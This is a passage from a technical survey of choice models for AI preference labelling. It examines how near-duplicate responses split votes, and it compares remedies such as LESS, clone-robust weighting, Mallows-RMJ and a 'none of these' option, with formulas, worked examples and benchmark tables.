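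We can use earlier results to estimate $\lambda$ for AI responses. Adding a near-copy of a response to its nest changes the log-odds between that response and an unrelated one by $(1-\lambda)\ln 2$. Bakshi and colleagues measured an average shift of 0.10 with AI judges, which implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.86. The model also predicts that comparisons within a nest are more decisive by a factor of $1/\lambda$. On Chatbot Arena, votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as expected, which implies a $\lambda$ of 0.73. Both estimates are much closer to 1, the ordinary logit, than to 0, complete vote splitting.

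If the developer knows the nests, they can estimate $\lambda$ from pairwise comparisons. Suppose "cat" and "feline" differ in quality, and comparing each with "dog" implies a reward gap of 0.50 between them. If people compare them directly and the log-odds are 0.68, then $\lambda=0.50/0.68\approx0.74$. This doesn't work for copies of equal quality, because the log-odds between them are zero for any $\lambda$. The nests may also be hard to define for open-ended text, where two answers can have the same style but different conclusions.

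Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, replaced nests with a continuous measure of similarity. They wanted robots to infer people's preferences from their movements. A robot arm can follow endless slight variations of one path, and a logit treats each as a separate option. Their model, LESS, divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the available options, including itself:

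$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{r_i}/\sum_{j\in S}s_{ij}}{\sum_{k\in S}\big(e^{r_k}/\sum_{j\in S}s_{kj}\big)}.$$

The similarity $s_{ij}$ is highest for options with identical features and falls towards zero as their features differ more. If we scale it so that $s_{ii}=1$, each of two exact copies gets half its usual weight, and each of ten gets a tenth. In the screen with two short answers and one long one, LESS recovers the reward gap of $\ln 1.5$ that annotators show when comparing answers in pairs. Since $s_{ij}=s_{ji}$, the discounts cancel when only two options are shown. The reward $r_i$ is therefore the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward, and a developer could train a policy on it without the ambiguity of a halo model's base values.

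To test LESS on people, Bobu and colleagues showed participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When one good path went left and one went right, 47.5 percent chose the left path. A second group saw the same two paths plus two more good ones on the right. The logit predicted that the left path's share would fall to 23 percent, while LESS predicted no change. The actual share was 41 percent. With 37 people in the second group, the margin of error was about 16 percentage points, so the result is evidence against the logit but does not show that the added paths took votes only from the original right path.

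Bobu and colleagues also simulated people whose choices followed either LESS or the logit. Each model inferred preferences better when the choices followed that same model. Using LESS is therefore risky if annotators barely split votes between similar responses. The 0.10 shift in log-odds corresponds to a similarity of only about 0.11 between answers from related models, so a developer should fit the strength of the discount to labels instead of taking it from embeddings alone.

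The LESS discount also doesn't depend on quality. Suppose A and B are equally good, and we add a flawed copy of A whose reward is 3 lower and whose similarity to A is 0.9. Almost nobody chooses the copy, so it takes few choices from A. But LESS reduces A's weight by nearly half and predicts that B's share will rise from 50 to 64 percent. An attraction effect would move choices toward A instead. The nested logit avoids most of this error because a poor response adds little to the sum for its nest.

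The compromise effect causes a similar problem. People often favour a middle option, but LESS gives it a smaller share than either extreme because it is the most similar to the other options. If a medium response has a similarity of 0.6 to each extreme, and the extremes have a similarity of 0.13 to each other, LESS gives the medium response 28 percent of choices among three equally good responses.

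### Correcting for copies across the dataset

Copies can also distort a reward model when they never appear on the same screen, because they change which opponents count most in the average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues define a property that rules this out, called robustness to approximate clones. An algorithm has this property if, for any set of responses and any tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than $\delta$ and gives the two near-copies rewards within $\delta$ of each other. The definition assumes that the labels match the population's true win rates both before and after the addition.

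Standard Bradley-Terry fitting with a penalty on large rewards fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues therefore give each response $x$ a weight $w(x)$ and minimise

$$-\sum_{x,y}w(x)w(y)\,P(x\succ y)\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_x w(x)r(x)^2.$$

The weight of $x$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are closer to $x$ than to any other response in the dataset. For example, suppose the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset contains the points (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last point at (0.9,1) changes the weights of the first two only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy gets a weight of 0.395, and the original's weight falls to 0.025. This uneven split does little harm, because the two have nearly the same win rates.

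The estimator orders responses by their weighted average win rate. In the earlier example where adding a copy of $c$ moved first place from $a$ to $b$, $c$ and its copy would share the weight of $c$, so $a$ would stay first. The method also worked on the descriptions of Paris, where the average rewards for food, art and romance stayed roughly the same after the researchers added near-duplicates.

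Applying the method to an ordinary preference dataset is harder. The theory assumes many comparisons of every pair, but an AI response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, so that each group has more labels. The developer must also decide what counts as a possible response. A strange response could receive a large weight simply because no others are similar to it. The published version of the clone-robust paper mentions that Berriaud and Wattenhofer independently proposed a different weighting scheme in 2025.

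The definition also assumes that annotators value near-copies almost equally. "This dose is safe" and "This dose is not safe" may have similar embeddings, but people should value them very differently.

Weighting cannot repair labels already distorted by vote splitting. In the earlier example, where the developer turned choices among two short answers and one long one into pairwise wins, the long answer won 57 percent of the time. Halving the weights of the short answers leaves that win rate unchanged, so the long answer still gets the higher reward.

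### Changing the choice rule

Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), Tang and Feng's framework, lets a developer replace the logit inside DPO with another choice model. Their best results come from a model called Mallows-RMJ, which uses only the order of the responses and ignores the size of the gaps between them. It assumes a central ranking for each prompt. If $d$ responses on the screen rank above response $i$, its probability is

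$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{\phi^{d}}{1+\phi+\cdots+\phi^{|S|-1}},$$

where $\phi$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much choices vary. With $\phi=0.5$, the better of two responses gets 2/3 of the choices, and three responses get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

This rule breaks IIA. The odds of A over B are 2 to 1 when only those two are shown, but 4 to 1 if a third response ranks between them. A third response that ranks below both leaves the odds unchanged. Only the third response's rank matters, so a near-copy and an unrelated answer in the same position have the same effect. Mallows-RMJ therefore doesn't solve the duplicate problem. When two short answers get 30 percent of choices each and a long one gets 40, the central ranking that fits best puts the long answer first. The rule also can't represent an attraction effect in which adding one response raises another's share.

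Fitting the rule means penalising the policy for each response that it ranks above the annotator's choice. A simple count has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng use a smooth approximation. If annotators choose response $w$, the loss is

$$-\log\phi\sum_{i\in S,\,i\neq w}\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\rho(i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\rho(w)}\right).$$

Prompts with more consistent choices have a smaller $\phi$, so they get more weight. The loss from each rival cannot exceed $-\log\phi$, whereas the DPO loss can grow without limit. When a label contradicts a reward gap of 5 in the current policy, the slope of the DPO loss is 0.993, while the slope of the sigmoid here is 0.007. Labels that contradict a strong preference of the policy therefore have little effect on training. This may help with random mistakes, but it does not help when most labels favor the wrong option.

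The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length. The figures are percentages of answers that an AI judge preferred to a reference model's, and the third column corrects for length.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
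| SimPO, pairs | 38.8 | 44.2 | 33.5 |
| DPO, all pairs from top-two rankings | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Logit, best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

Mallows-RMJ scores much higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, but correcting for length removes almost all of the difference. The gain on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical prompts, is stronger evidence, although it did not hold for every base model. When Tang and Feng trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO scored 19.3 percent on Arena-Hard and Mallows-RMJ scored 16.9 percent. The results also show that splitting a ranking into all its pairs can be worse than using ordinary pairs.

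A reward model supplied the labels by scoring each response separately, so no response could influence the score of another. The improvements are therefore not evidence about context effects and must have come from something else, such as the shape of the loss or the extra responses per prompt.

### Letting annotators reject every response

When annotators have to choose between two responses, their labels show which is better but not whether either is good. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that forcing a choice can make a lack of preference look like disagreement between people. Annotators for one public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could mark both responses as invalid, but its developers excluded those cases from training.

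Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use such answers to train the reward model. They add a "none of these" option and fix its reward at zero, so that

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k}}.$$

The reward is now the log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything. A positive reward means the response is acceptable for that prompt, whereas an ordinary reward has no meaningful zero. The developer should not rebalance the dataset to make rejections more or less common, because doubling their number, for example, would lower every reward by $\ln 2$.

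Rho and Lee applied the model to best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a system generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If all the responses are bad, this method returns the least bad one, and a larger $N$ makes it more likely that an error in the reward model will make a bad response look acceptable. In a test on 1,000 prompts, the system accepted 104 unacceptable responses with one sample per prompt and 210 with 32.

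Generating two batches of 16 and raising the acceptance threshold as samples accumulated reduced the number to 63. The average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the new labels, because the baseline used the same reward model with a threshold of zero. The experiment was also small and artificial. A 270-million-parameter model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier with added Gumbel noise stood in for the annotator, so the simulated choices satisfied IIA by construction.

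The model still assumes IIA, as Rho and Lee acknowledge, so near-duplicates can distort its measure of acceptability. Suppose 60 percent of annotators would accept an answer and 40 percent would reject it, which gives a reward of $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. If the screen shows two copies of the answer, each gets 30 percent of the choices and "none" still gets 40 percent. The fitted reward falls to $\ln(0.3/0.4)=-0.29$, and the model classifies an acceptable answer as unacceptable. A rejection button is therefore useful alongside a correction for vote splitting, but not as a substitute for one.

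### The remedies side by side

Some of the remedies can work together. For example, a developer could use a logarithmic discount for similar responses and keep halo terms for decoys:

$$u_i(S)=r_i-\kappa\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\in S,\,j\neq i}s_{ij}\Big)+\sum_{j\in S,\,j\neq i}t_i\cdot c_j.$$

The discount handles any number of exact copies with one strength parameter, $\kappa$, and the halo terms can offset it when a flawed copy makes people choose the original more often. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on preference labels.

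In the table below, "derived" means that the answer follows from a model's formula or from simulated choices. "Tested" means that researchers checked it on preference labels or human choices, but none of those tests used people's judgments of AI responses. "Untested" means that the answer is plausible but no derivation or experiment supports it. The mixed tastes column shows whether the remedy can represent groups with different preferences.

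| Remedy | Duplicates | Decoys | Compromise | Mixed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo terms | Partly: overcorrect for many copies (derived) | Yes, for one decoy (derived) | Partly: may fail with four or more responses (derived) | Partly: cannot tell them from context effects (derived) |
| Pairs only | Partly: copies elsewhere still matter (tested, AI annotators) | Yes: no third response (derived) | Yes: no third response (derived) | No (derived) |
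| Removing near-duplicates | Partly: misses shared appeal (untested) | Partly: removes flawed copies (untested) | No (derived) | No (derived) |
| Mixed logit | Yes (derived) | No rise in share (derived) | Partly: no rise in share (derived) | Yes (tested, moral dilemmas and AI choices) |
| Correlated probit | Yes (derived) | No rise in share (derived) | Partly: no rise in share (derived) | Yes, with small gains (tested, food and films) |
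| Nested logit | Yes, if the nests are right (derived) | No rise in share (derived) | No, if nests follow similarity (derived) | Partly: only through shared noise (derived) |
| LESS | Yes, for similar features (tested, paths on a grid) | No: can worsen the error (derived) | No: can worsen the error (derived) | No (derived) |
| Clone-robust weights | Partly: not vote splitting on a screen (tested, AI annotators) | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) |
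| Mallows-RMJ | No (derived) | No rise in share (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) |
| "None of these" option | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) |
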